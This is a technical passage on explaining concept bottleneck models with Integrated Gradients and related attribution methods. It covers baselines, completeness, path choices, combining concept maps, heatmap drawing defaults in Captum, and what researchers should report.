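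If the logit for "striped wing" is −2 for the black image and 5 for the photograph, the attributions add up to the difference, 7, rather than to the photograph's score of 5. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, so that the attributions divide up the output itself, but they were writing about outputs between 0 and 1. A logit of zero corresponds to a probability of 0.5, which does not indicate that the concept is absent. The baseline's score is worth checking for every concept, because a black image could score quite high for "black wing", leaving only a small difference for the attributions to divide up.

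The completeness proof requires care for ReLU networks because their gradients jump. Lerma and Lucas (2021) show in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that completeness can fail even if a function is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Cantor's staircase function, for example, climbs from 0 to 1, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the integral would be zero. They prove completeness for functions whose steepness has an upper limit, which include the usual networks, as long as the partial derivatives exist at almost every point of the path. This condition fails for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, where the two inputs are always equal and neither partial derivative exists. Software still returns a number there because it assigns derivatives at ties by convention.

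The saturated model from the previous section, $S(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, shows how the approximation can go wrong. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the derivative is 1 until $x$ reaches 1, halfway along the path, and 0 after that. Its average is therefore ½, and the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, which equals the whole change in the output.

With ten steps, the sum above evaluates the derivative at 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2. Only the first four points lie below 1, and software normally sets the derivative at the kink to 0, so the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac{4}{10} = 0.8$. With a hundred steps, 49 points lie below the kink and the attribution is 0.98. Ten steps at the interval midpoints (0.1, 0.3 and so on) give exactly 1, because five points lie on each side of the kink.

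A user can detect the first error without knowing the exact answer, because the attributions add up to 0.8 but the output rose by 1. The sum therefore needs more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend this check and report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the change in output. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a highly nonlinear translation model. At 200 steps, computing maps for all 112 bird concepts takes 22,400 backward passes per photograph.

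Individual attributions can be wrong even when the check passes, because errors can cancel. Suppose the output is $S(x_1) - S(x_2)$, where $S$ is the saturated model, and both pixels go from 0 to 2. Ten right-endpoint steps give attributions of 0.8 and −0.8. These correctly add up to zero, since the output does not change, but each is 20% too small in magnitude. As an extra precaution, one can double the number of steps and see whether the map changes.

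### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues arrived at their formula by first deciding which properties an attribution method should have. They had found that no experiment they could think of would show whether a strange map came from the model, from the attribution method or from the unnatural images used in the test. Besides completeness, they proposed these axioms:

- *Sensitivity*: if the photograph and the baseline differ in one input and produce different outputs, that input gets a nonzero attribution.
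- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- *Linearity*: the attributions for a weighted sum of two outputs are the same weighted sum of their attributions.
- *Dummy*: an input that never affects the output gets zero.
- *Symmetry*: suppose that swapping two inputs never changes the output. If they also have equal values in the photograph and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

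Plain gradients violate sensitivity, as the saturated model shows. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two earlier methods that pass scores backwards through a network, violate implementation invariance. They replace derivatives with finite differences, for which the chain rule does not generally hold, so their attributions depend on how the network divides its calculation into layers.

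Linearity is especially useful in a CBM. If the label predictor $f$ is linear and its inputs are concept logits, the Integrated Gradients map for a species logit is the sum of the concept maps, each multiplied by its concept's weight. When $f$ is not linear, it is still possible to divide the target map by concept. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) describe the necessary formula in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, where they use it for hidden neurons. With the concept scores $c_j = g_j(x)$ as the hidden layer, the part of pixel $i$'s attribution that passes through concept $j$ is

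$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial c_j}\,\frac{\partial g_j}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha,$$

where the derivatives are those at each point on the path. Adding these parts over all concepts gives back the target map. A bright wing in that map can therefore be traced to "striped wing", "grey leg" or any other concept.

The axioms allow more than one way to divide credit among inputs. Consider $S = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with the baseline $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,3)$. Along the straight path, $x_1$ is always the smaller input, so only its derivative is nonzero, and Integrated Gradients gives it the whole output of 1. The Shapley-Shubik method switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over every possible order. Whichever input switches second raises the minimum from 0 to 1, so each gets ½. If a concept score depended on the weaker of two visual cues, Integrated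 Gradients would highlight only the weaker cue, while Shapley-Shubik would highlight both. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. They favour Integrated Gradients for images partly because the number of orders is enormous even for a picture of 100 by 100 pixels.

### Is Integrated Gradients the only such method?

In the original paper, Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that the axioms single out Integrated Gradients, but the argument rests on two claims that are false as stated. The first is that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. Any route from the baseline to the photograph defines a path method, such as one that brightens the left half of the image before the right. The second claim is that only the straight path preserves symmetry.

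The first claim relies on a theorem about sharing the cost of a project among its participants. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that in the cost-sharing problem, extra demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. Neither assumption holds for neural networks. Without them, the axioms also allow paths that double back, which the theorem excludes. Take $S = x_1x_2$ and a path that goes once around the edge of the unit square, from $(0,0)$ through $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$ back to the start, then through $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$. The attributions are −1 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. They correctly add up to 1, but a negative score for $x_1$ makes little sense when raising $x_1$ never lowers the output.

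Lerma and Lucas found a gap in the second claim. Symmetry constrains the path only when two inputs have equal values in both the photograph and the baseline, so the path may curve in all other cases. Their counterexample adds a bend that disappears exactly when the values match. They admit that the counterexample is artificial and see no reason to stop using the straight path.

In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) repair the argument with two more axioms. Non-decreasing positivity rules out negative attributions if moving any input from its baseline value towards its actual value never lowers the output. The only methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are those that average attributions over paths where no input reverses direction. Affine scale invariance requires attributions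 to stay the same when an input's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Among methods that use a single path of this kind, only Integrated Gradients satisfies both affine scale invariance and symmetry.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also give characterisations that do not assume a path. One uses proportionality, which requires that if a model depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero, each input's attribution is proportional to its value. This makes sense for investors who put money into a common fund, but perhaps less so for pixels. They doubt that there is a single best attribution method.

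The axioms hold for any baseline, but an unsuitable baseline can hide the pixels that matter. Sundararajan and colleagues' conclusion that the axiomatic approach rules out artefacts of the attribution method is therefore too strong.

### Why a black leg disappears

A pixel with the same value in the photograph and the baseline has $x_i - x'_i = 0$, so its attribution is zero regardless of how the model uses it. With a black baseline, a black leg cannot appear in the map for "black leg". Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a blackbird, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) shows a killer whale whose black parts stay dark in the map. The same factor shrinks the attributions of very dark pixels, which are close to the baseline.

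By completeness, the credit must then go to other pixels. Suppose a model detects a black leg by its contrast with a bright background, with $S = x_{\text{background}} - x_{\text{leg}}$. In the photograph the background is 1 and the leg is 0, so the output is 1. Any uniform baseline gives an output of 0, and the attributions always add up to 1, but their division depends entirely on the baseline:

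| Baseline | Attribution of the leg | Attribution of the background |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | 1 |
| Mid-grey (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| White (1) | 1 | 0 |

All three rows come from the same model, which uses the leg. A researcher who saw only the black-baseline map might conclude that the model relies on the background. So for dark concepts, a map that misses the named part is not evidence that the model ignores that part, unless the researcher has also tried a baseline of another colour.

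The leg's zero attribution is correct for a comparison between a black image and the photograph, because the leg is black in both. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats this dependence on a baseline as a possible advantage, because an explicit baseline makes clear what the input is compared with. But a person who asks why the model predicted "black leg" usually doesn't have a comparison with a black image in mind.

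Most image networks expect normalised inputs, in which a program has subtracted a mean from each colour channel and divided by a standard deviation. A baseline of zeros is then a mean colour instead of black. With the usual settings for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, zero is a grey with red, green and blue at 48.5%, 45.6% and 40.6% of full brightness, and black is about −2.12, −2.04 and −1.80. With a zero baseline applied after normalisation, pixels of this grey therefore receive no attribution, while black pixels can. Papers often treat zero and black baselines as the same. Kim and colleagues, for example, describe their baseline both as a black image and as a zero tensor, which is accurate only if the zeros go in before normalisation. By affine scale invariance, normalisation does not change the map as long as the baseline is converted in the same way as the photograph.

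### Blur, noise and averages

Any uniform baseline gives zero attribution to pixels of its own colour. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* examines several alternatives. One is the maximum-distance baseline, which gives each pixel the valid value furthest from its actual one, so no pixel automatically gets zero attribution. However, the result resembles a high-contrast negative of the photograph and still contains much of its information, so it represents the absence of a bird poorly.

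A blurred copy of the photograph, used as the baseline, lacks detail but keeps the broad areas of colour. It suits "striped wing", because blurring removes the stripes, but is much less suitable for "grey wing", because a uniformly grey wing hardly changes when blurred and so gets almost no attribution.

A baseline of random noise isn't biased towards one colour, but some of its pixels will match the photograph by chance and receive no attribution. Averaging the maps from many random baselines fills these gaps. Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, uses training photographs as the baselines. The attributions then add up to the photograph's score minus the average score of the baselines, so a concept map shows what sets this bird apart from a typical training image. Averaging over baselines takes more samples to converge than using a single baseline. *Local Path Integration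 for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients also often exaggerates the importance of irrelevant background.

In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) measured how well maps from different baselines match regions that people had marked. Their score is the probability that a random pixel inside the region has a higher attribution than a random pixel outside it, so 0.5 is chance. For plain Integrated Gradients they found:

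| Baseline | ImageNet (Inception) | Open Images | Retina photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Average of black and white | 0.667 | 0.572 | 0.824 |
| Average of two random images | 0.689 | 0.600 | 0.791 |

Random baselines did best on everyday photographs and worst on retinas. One possible reason is that retina photographs have a black surround, and a black baseline gives black pixels zero attribution. Knee x-rays also have dark backgrounds and might behave the same way. The differences are modest. On Open Images, a simple edge detector, which uses no model, scored 0.606, higher than Integrated Gradients with any of the three baselines.

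*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compared baselines by removing the highest-scoring pixels. Training images and uniform noise did well as baselines, and so did blurred images, especially when the test removed pixels by blurring them. Both the test and the baseline require a choice of how to represent a missing pixel, and the test may favour baselines based on the same choice. The article does not recommend a particular baseline.

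Recent work has not settled the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey note that even the mean image of ImageNet, a uniform grey, is unlike any real photograph. A path from an unrealistic baseline starts among images where training has not constrained the network's gradients. *FRInGe* (2026) stresses that different baselines can produce qualitatively different explanations, and proposes a version of Integrated Gradients based on the geometry of probability distributions.

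*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses a baseline from the opposite class. To explain why a model predicted a tumour in a microscope slide, the method samples patches from slides without tumours. The paper reports that zero, mean and random baselines were unsatisfactory. For the concept "striped wing", the baseline would be photographs of birds without striped wings. With class-level labels, these would all come from other species, which also differ in their beaks and breasts, so the map could highlight those differences too.

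*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) averages over baselines drawn from the path itself, between the original baseline and the photograph. If the draws are uniform, a short calculation gives

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \alpha\,\frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

which is Integrated Gradients with more weight on gradients close to the photograph. In the saturated example this reduces the attribution from 1 to 0.25, because the output rises early on the path, where the weight is low. The paper presents the method as a solution to the problem of choosing a baseline, but it leaves the black leg invisible. A leg that is black at both ends of the path is black in every image between them.

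### Other paths

Integrated Gradients maps of photographs are often speckled, even with a suitable baseline and enough steps. Kapishnikov and colleagues trace some of the specks to the straight path. In one of their examples, the output hardly changed after the first 30% of the path, but the gradients stayed large. Gradients at different steps tend to resemble one another, so contributions from irrelevant pixels build up rather than cancelling as they would if the gradients pointed in random directions.

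At each step, Guided Integrated Gradients takes the pixels that have not yet reached their final values and moves the 10% with the smallest derivatives towards the photograph. It changes pixels with large derivatives later, when those derivatives may have fallen. The attributions still satisfy completeness. On ImageNet, the score for agreement with human-marked regions rose from 0.655 to 0.712. On retinal images it fell from 0.833 to 0.619, but forcing the path to return to the straight line at 20 points raised it to 0.863.

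The guided path depends on the model's output, so each concept gets a different path. Linearity then no longer holds in general, and the concept maps need not add up to the species map. The guided path may also help less with closely related classes. In tests by Kim and colleagues, it beat the straight path with all three networks on ImageNet, but in only three of six comparisons on pet breeds and flower species, which are closer to the task of telling 200 bird species apart.

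Kim and colleagues propose Spectral Integrated Gradients, which uses a path that adds coarse structure before fine detail. They treat the difference between the photograph and the baseline as a matrix for each colour channel, use singular value decomposition to split it into simple patterns, and add these to the image from largest to smallest. The method had the best score in seven of nine comparisons and took about 16% longer than the standard method. They note that their derivation justifies the order of the patterns but does not prove that the attributions are faithful.

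On the spectral path, the black leg can receive nonzero attribution, because a partial sum of patterns usually gives a black pixel some other value before it returns to black. The same can happen with Blur Integrated Gradients, which starts from a heavily blurred photograph and gradually sharpens it. Dark parts can therefore show up in these maps, but their attribution comes from intermediate images in which the leg was not black. This makes it harder to interpret than attribution based on a comparison with a plain background.

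Another weakness of Integrated Gradients is that small changes to an image can rearrange the attribution map. In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, for example, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) altered a photograph of a windflower so slightly that the network still classified it correctly, but only 0.1% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. With networks they had trained to have stable attributions, about 60% did. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks there may be no fixed limit on how much the map changes relative to the change in the image.

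*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (November 2026) addresses this by changing how each step distributes credit. At every step it takes the change in the output and divides it among the inputs using the weights

$$w_i = \frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}},$$

where $g_i$ is the derivative for input $i$ and a larger $\tau$ spreads the credit more evenly. The weights add up to 1, so completeness holds. The maps were on average about 47 times more stable than those of the next-best method, with almost no difference in tests that add or remove pixels.

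These gains require giving up the dummy axiom. The weight of an input is never zero, so even a pixel that does not affect the model's output gets some credit. A black leg can now receive credit, but the formula no longer depends on how far a pixel has moved from the baseline. Some of the extra stability may come from spreading credit evenly, since a completely uniform map would be almost perfectly stable but would not show which pixels mattered.

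### Adding SmoothGrad noise

SmoothGrad can average Integrated Gradients maps in the same way as gradient maps, using the same baseline for every noisy copy. The attributions then add up to the average score of the noisy copies minus the baseline's score, so the completeness check should use that average instead of the photograph's own score. With 50 copies and 200 steps per copy, one map takes 10,000 backward passes, and maps for all 112 bird concepts take 1.12 million.

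Adding noise to the photograph does not make the black leg visible. The leg's pixels differ slightly from the baseline in each noisy copy, but the differences are as often negative as positive, so in a linear model their average contribution is zero. A user can instead add the noise to the baseline, by drawing baselines from a Gaussian distribution centered on the photograph. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that this form of expected gradients closely resembles SmoothGrad multiplied by the input. The main differences are that expected gradients multiplies each gradient by the noise alone and samples gradients along the whole path between the noisy image and the photograph.

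Kapishnikov and colleagues tested adding SmoothGrad to Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. On ImageNet, this raised the maps' agreement with human-marked regions from 0.63–0.67 to 0.74–0.78, depending on the network. On Open Images, agreement rose from 0.557 to 0.662, but on the 165 retina photographs it fell from 0.833 to 0.637. They suggest that sparse maps suit retinas better because the signs of disease can be very small. A bone spur or a bird's eye also covers few pixels, so a smoothing level that improves the map for a whole bird could worsen the map for either of these concepts.

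## Making maps for concepts and for targets

Making a map for a concept bottleneck model takes six steps: choose the output, choose a method and its settings, compute the attributions, combine maps if the question requires it, draw the result, and record the choices.

The first step needs care because a CBM has two sets of outputs. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2023) numbers the 112 bird concepts, and the striped wing pattern is 110. Output 110 of $g$ is therefore "striped wing", but output 110 of the whole model $f(g(x))$ is a species, and a program will produce a plausible heatmap for either. If the developers saved the CBM as a single network, the concept is a hidden unit. Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch models, documents a variant of Integrated Gradients for this case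 in *Neuron Attribution*.

Margeloiu and colleagues used only training photographs for which both their joint and independent models predicted the concept correctly. This makes the two models easier to compare, but it leaves out unseen photographs and mistaken predictions, which users often want to understand.

### Combining the values of one concept

Because the bird concepts are one-hot, "wing pattern" has four outputs and therefore four maps, one each for solid, spotted, striped and multi-coloured. To combine them into a single map, Margeloiu and colleagues describe taking either a plain mean or a weighted mean, with softmax weights that give more weight to the values the model predicts more strongly.

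The plain mean can erase the pixels that matter most. Suppose a pixel on a dark stripe has an attribution of +0.4 for "striped", −0.2 for "solid" and −0.2 for "spotted". Its mean is 0. With weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 it is

$$0.9(0.4) + 0.05(-0.2) + 0.05(-0.2) = 0.34.$$

This kind of cancellation is expected, since evidence for stripes is usually evidence against a solid or spotted wing. Integrated Gradients is linear, so the mean of several maps is the map for the mean of their logits, and few people want to know what raises the logits for solid, spotted and striped wings together. The pixels that remain after averaging are those that raise all the logits, perhaps only because they show a bird.

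For gradient maps, the weighted mean has an exact meaning too. If the weights are the softmax of the logits $z_j$, then

$$\sum_j \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The function on the right is a smooth version of the maximum, so the weighted map is close to the gradient map of the highest-scoring value. The identity fails for Integrated Gradients because the weights would have to change along the path. The weights in the example result when the logit for "striped" is about 2.9 higher than the other two.

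Margeloiu and colleagues describe their weights as the softmax of "the one-hot-encoded concepts themselves", which could mean either the logits or values of 0 and 1. With values of 0 and 1, the weights would be only 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, and the pixel would score 0.15. A softmax also depends only on the differences between logits. If a branch hides the wing and the model gives every pattern a logit of −5, the weights are equal and the cancellation returns.

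The paper's main figure for wing pattern uses the plain mean of the solid, spotted and striped maps, and leaves out the multi-coloured one. The maps cover the whole bird. Averaging cannot have moved attribution from the wing to the body, but it could have dimmed the wing relative to the body. The figure also shows the three maps separately, which is the safest practice. If a single map is necessary, the map for the predicted value is easy to interpret, and so is a map for the difference between two logits, such as "striped" minus "solid".

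### From concept maps to a target map

The gradient map for a species needs no combining by hand, because the chain rule already combines the concept maps. Write $S_y$ for the score of species $y$ and $M_j$ for the gradient map of concept $j$. Then

$$\frac{\partial S_y}{\partial x} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{\partial f_y}{\partial c_j}\,\frac{\partial g_j}{\partial x} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_{yj}\,M_j(x),$$

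where the last step assumes that $f$ is linear, with weight $w_{yj}$ from concept $j$ to species $y$. The same sum holds for SmoothGrad if every map uses the same noisy copies.

The maps $M_j$ must describe the scores that $f$ receives. If $f$ receives probabilities, each logit map enters the sum with the weight $w_{yj}\,p_j(1-p_j)$, which is tiny when $p_j$ is close to 0 or 1. Suppose "striped wing" has $p = 0.998$, "grey leg" has $p = 0.6$, and both have $w_{yj} = 2$. The stripes add about 2.0 to the species score and the legs add 1.2. But in the gradient map for the species, the logit map for "grey leg" has about 120 times the weight of the one for "striped wing", so the map mostly shows the evidence for the less certain concept. Integrated Gradients is less prone to this because its path usually includes images in which the stripes are still faint and their probability is rising.

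A species map reveals less about the individual concepts when their maps overlap. Suppose a species score gives a weight of 2 to "striped wing" and 1 to "grey leg", and consider one wing pixel and one leg pixel. If each concept has a derivative of 1 at its own pixel and 0 at the other, the species map is 2 at the wing pixel and 1 at the leg pixel. If both concepts instead have a derivative of 1 at the wing pixel and 0 at the leg pixel, the species map is 3 at the wing pixel and 0 at the leg pixel. A viewer would conclude that leg colour played no part, although a third of the wing pixel's value came through "grey leg". If the weights were 2 and −2, the species map would be 0 at the wing pixel even though both concepts depend on it.

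In the extreme case, every concept map is the same map $M$ multiplied by a number $a_j$. The species map is then $\big(\sum_j w_{yj}a_j\big)M$, so the maps for all 200 species are also multiples of $M$. Taking absolute values and rescaling would make their heatmaps identical.

Real concept maps can come fairly close to this. Furby and colleagues made maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes scores backwards through the network, and found that concepts with similar scores often had similar maps. On a photograph of a Bewick's wren, for example, "brown crown" and "pointed wings" had scores of 0.9973 and 0.9980 and much the same map. The bird's eye was often prominent, whatever the concept. In later experiments with playing cards, they point to one cause. When the two, three and four of hearts always appear together, training gives the model no information about which pixels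 belong to which card.

Users can still separate the concepts with the formula that Lundstrom and colleagues give for hidden neurons. Captum, where the result is called conductance, can return it as either a pixel map for one concept or one number per concept. When $f$ is linear, the number for a concept is its weight times the difference between its scores for the photograph and the baseline image. These numbers can differ a great deal even when the concepts' pixel maps overlap heavily.

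### From concept scores to the target

Attribution from concepts to the target leaves out the image and uses $f$ alone. For a linear $f$, the gradient with respect to concept $j$ is its weight, which is the same for every photograph, and SmoothGrad returns the same number. Integrated Gradients takes the photograph into account:

$$A_j = (c_j - c'_j)\int_0^1 w_j\,d\alpha = w_j\,(c_j - c'_j),$$

where $c'_j$ is the concept's baseline score. With a baseline of zero, this is the product that Aysel and colleagues call local importance.

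Suppose a species score is $2c_1 - c_2$, where "striped wing" has $c_1 = 0.9$ and "grey leg" has $c_2 = 0.4$. With a baseline of zero, the attributions are 1.8 and −0.4, which add up to the score of 1.4. With a baseline of 0.5 for both concepts, they are 0.8 and +0.1, which add up to the change of 0.9 from the baseline score. "Grey leg" now counts in favour of the species, because its score is lower than the baseline and the species tends not to have grey legs. The attributions differ because the first baseline represents a bird with neither feature, while the second represents a bird about which the model is undecided.

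This helps interpret a puzzling result from Furby and colleagues' 2023 paper. They applied LRP to four bird models, each with a single linear layer as $f$. In the two models with a sigmoid between $g$ and $f$, only concepts predicted as present received positive relevance. In the two without a sigmoid, concepts predicted as absent often received positive relevance and those predicted as present received negative relevance. Furby and colleagues suggest that these models had learned to prioritise the absence of concepts, but do not settle why.

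Part of the difference comes from the sigmoid, which gives an absent concept a score near 0. Multiplying that score by any weight gives a result near 0, so absent concepts could hardly receive relevance in the first two models. Without a sigmoid, an absent concept has a negative logit, which a negative weight turns into a positive contribution. This does not explain why present concepts would count against a species that the model correctly predicted, but the way LRP scales its results might. In the paper's example of a Baltimore oriole, the relevances add up to about 1, as they would if the software had divided each product of weight and score by the total. If the total is negative, this division reverses every sign. In another of the paper's examples, the same model shows the opposite pattern, with present concepts positive and absent ones negative or zero, which fits this explanation.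 Anyone who repeats the test should first check the sign of the species score.

The oriole also shows how thinly the credit can spread. In the appendix's table for the independent model, the top three concepts are yellow underparts (6.9%), striped wing (6.6%) and multi-coloured tail (6.3%), and 38 concepts contribute something. (The main text gives a different top three for what it describes as the same photograph.)

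### Agreement with an oracle

A concept attribution is easier to trust if the model uses the concept as a person would. To test this, Margeloiu and colleagues gave the independent model's label predictor the true concept values, which they called a concept oracle. They used Integrated Gradients to compare which concepts mattered to the oracle and to other models. On CUB, the $R^2$ between the oracle's attributions and the sequential model's was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement, and between the oracle's and the joint model's it was 0.24. Between the sequential and joint models it was only 0.07. They conclude that these models use the concept scores as proxies for information about the target.

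The low numbers could also have other causes. The oracle receives true concept values, while the other models receive predictions, some of them wrong. The independent model would have been a useful reference because it shares the oracle's label predictor and differs only in the concept scores, but the paper gives no $R^2$ for it. Concepts can also be correlated. Many birds with a black crown also have a black forehead and nape, so two equally accurate label predictors could divide the weight among these concepts differently.

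The x-ray test in the same paper is more convincing. Margeloiu and colleagues trained knee models with only one concept in the bottleneck and compared each with an oracle that knew that concept's true value. Across the ten concepts, the root mean square error was:

| Model | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
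| Oracle | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With one concept, the joint model did almost as well as with ten and much better than the oracle. For the tenth concept, its error was 0.44 and the oracle's was 0.80. The true value of one concept does not contain enough information for this, so the joint model's score must contain other information about the severity of the disease. If Integrated Gradients attributes most of a grade to "bone spur", the attribution is correct for the score but not for the bone spur itself.

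In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) define concepts-task leakage as occurring when the learned concept scores have more mutual information with the target than the true concepts do. In a toy problem where the target is "concept 1 or concept 2", they trained joint models with different weights on the concept loss. At a weight of $\lambda = 0.01$, the scores for concept 1 were distributed more like the target than like concept 1.

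Parisini and colleagues regard leakage as a defect that developers should measure and reduce. Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), arguing that an accurate model needs some information from outside the list of concepts when that list is incomplete. He trained a model on a version of CUB with only 22 concepts. He added 500 unlabelled units to the bottleneck and penalised the model for getting the species wrong when all the concepts had their true values. This model reached 73.3% species accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independent model without the extra units, and the two predicted the concepts about equally well.

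He also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, close to the 4.45 for two independent models trained from different random starts. Without the penalty, the overlap was only 2.01. The 4.45 suggests that weights are fairly reproducible, at least with 22 concepts, so a low overlap probably reflects a real difference in how a model uses its concepts. But similar weights don't show that the concept scores rest on the right pixels. The extra units also add as many as 500 terms to the chain-rule sum, so part of the species map belongs to no named concept.

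### Drawing the map

An attribution array has three signed numbers per pixel, which must be combined into one to draw a heatmap. If a pixel's red, green and blue attributions are 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, their sum is 0, so the pixel doesn't show up on the heatmap. Their largest absolute value is 0.5, and the sum of their absolute values is 1. For Integrated Gradients, the signed sum is the natural choice because it preserves completeness.

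The next choice is whether to keep the sign. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) shows maps both as absolute values and with different colours for positive and negative values. Signed colours distinguish pixels that lowered the score from those that raised it, provided that white stands for zero. Zennit's *Visualizing Results*, a guide from another attribution library, warns that normalisation can greatly change how interpretable a heatmap is. For example, if software stretches the colours from the lowest value, −0.2, to the highest, 1, white falls at 0.4 and pixels with no attribution look negative.

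The rule for capping extreme values can also change the picture a lot. Smilkov and colleagues cap values at the 99th percentile of pixels, while Captum by default caps the top values that together make up 2% of the total attribution. Suppose a map has 10,000 pixels, one with an attribution of 1,000 and the others spread evenly between 0 and 1. The percentile rule caps values at about 0.99, which makes the other pixels visible. Captum's rule leaves the single large value uncapped because it makes up about 17% of the total, so the map is scaled to 1,000 and every other pixel is at most 0.1% as bright.

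Captum also scales each map separately, so a concept whose largest attribution is 0.02 can look as bright as one whose largest is 2. To compare concepts, a user needs to draw their maps on a common scale.

Some maps, including those from Integrated Gradients, also include a factor for the pixel's value. Smilkov and colleagues note that an edge in the photograph can then produce an edge in the map, even if the gradients have none. This can seriously mislead readers of a map for "striped wing". If the average gradient is the same all over the wing, multiplying it by the bright and dark bands of the photograph still produces a striped map.

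Many papers lay the heatmap over the photograph, often in the "jet" colours that run from blue through green to red. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) points out that these colours can interfere with those of the image, and that unimportant regions stay visible and may draw the eye. It blurs the unimportant regions instead. Captum's overlay turns the photograph grey, which prevents the clash but removes the colour that a concept such as "red belly" refers to, so it helps to print the original alongside. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) studies heatmaps, contour lines and masks as separate encodings that may affect what people perceive. A mask shows only the pixels above a threshold, so how precise it looks depends on the threshold the researcher chose.

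### Software defaults and what to report

Margeloiu and colleagues used Captum's implementations as they came, and many users probably do the same. Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* lists version 0.9.0, and the library's documentation and code give these defaults:

| Step | Default |
|---|---|
| Gradients | Absolute value of each derivative |
| SmoothGrad | 5 noisy copies, standard deviation 1.0 |
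| Integrated Gradients | Baseline of zeros, 50 steps, no completeness check |
| Drawing | Channels summed, then absolute value; cap at 2% of total attribution |
| Overlay | Grey photograph, heatmap at 50% opacity |

Captum returns absolute gradients by default, so gradient maps for "solid", "spotted" and "striped" cannot cancel when a user averages them, whereas Integrated Gradients maps can. This default also affects SmoothGrad, because Captum's SmoothGrad wrapper averages whatever the wrapped method returns. If a pixel has derivatives of 3 and −3 in two noisy copies, the wrapper gives it 3, although the SmoothGrad formula gives 0. Setting `abs=False` makes the wrapper follow the formula.

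The noise level is in the units of the input. On images scaled from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 1.0 is 100% of the range, far above the recommended 10% to 20%. With the usual ImageNet normalisation, each channel spans about 4.4 units, so the same setting is about 23%. MONAI, a medical imaging library, instead sets the noise to 15% of the image's own range and uses 25 copies.

Captum's *Integrated Gradients* documentation describes Gauss-Legendre quadrature, which chooses and weights the points along the path instead of spacing them evenly. The completeness check requires `return_convergence_delta=True`. Setting `multiply_by_inputs=False` skips the multiplication by the distance from the baseline and returns the average gradient, whose values no longer add up to the change in output.

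A reader can reproduce and judge a concept map if its maker reports:

- how the CBM was trained, including $\lambda$, and whether $f$ receives logits or probabilities;
- the output explained, and whether it is a logit, a probability or a difference;
- which photographs the maps come from, and how the researcher chose them;
- the method and software version, with the noise as a share of the pixel range and the number of copies, or the baseline, number of steps and completeness error;
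- any combination of maps, with its weights;
- the treatment of channels and signs, the cap, and whether the maps share a scale.

It also helps to publish the signed arrays themselves, since nobody can recover the signs or the capped values from a finished heatmap.

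## Who uses these methods, and for what

Margeloiu and colleagues analysed their bird and knee models with Integrated Gradients because it had done well in tests of explanations and was "popular amongst practitioners". As evidence of its popularity they cite *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), an interview study that shares two authors with their paper. The interviews show that attribution methods were popular, but they offer very little evidence about Integrated Gradients.

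### The interviews behind the claim

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists, mostly in technology and finance, whose teams had no explanation tools and who described what they hoped to get from them. The other 30 or so, from about 20 organisations, provided the evidence about actual use. Of these, roughly a third were executives, half were researchers or engineers, and the rest were professors who had advised companies. Most of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, so they were probably more interested in explanations than a typical company.

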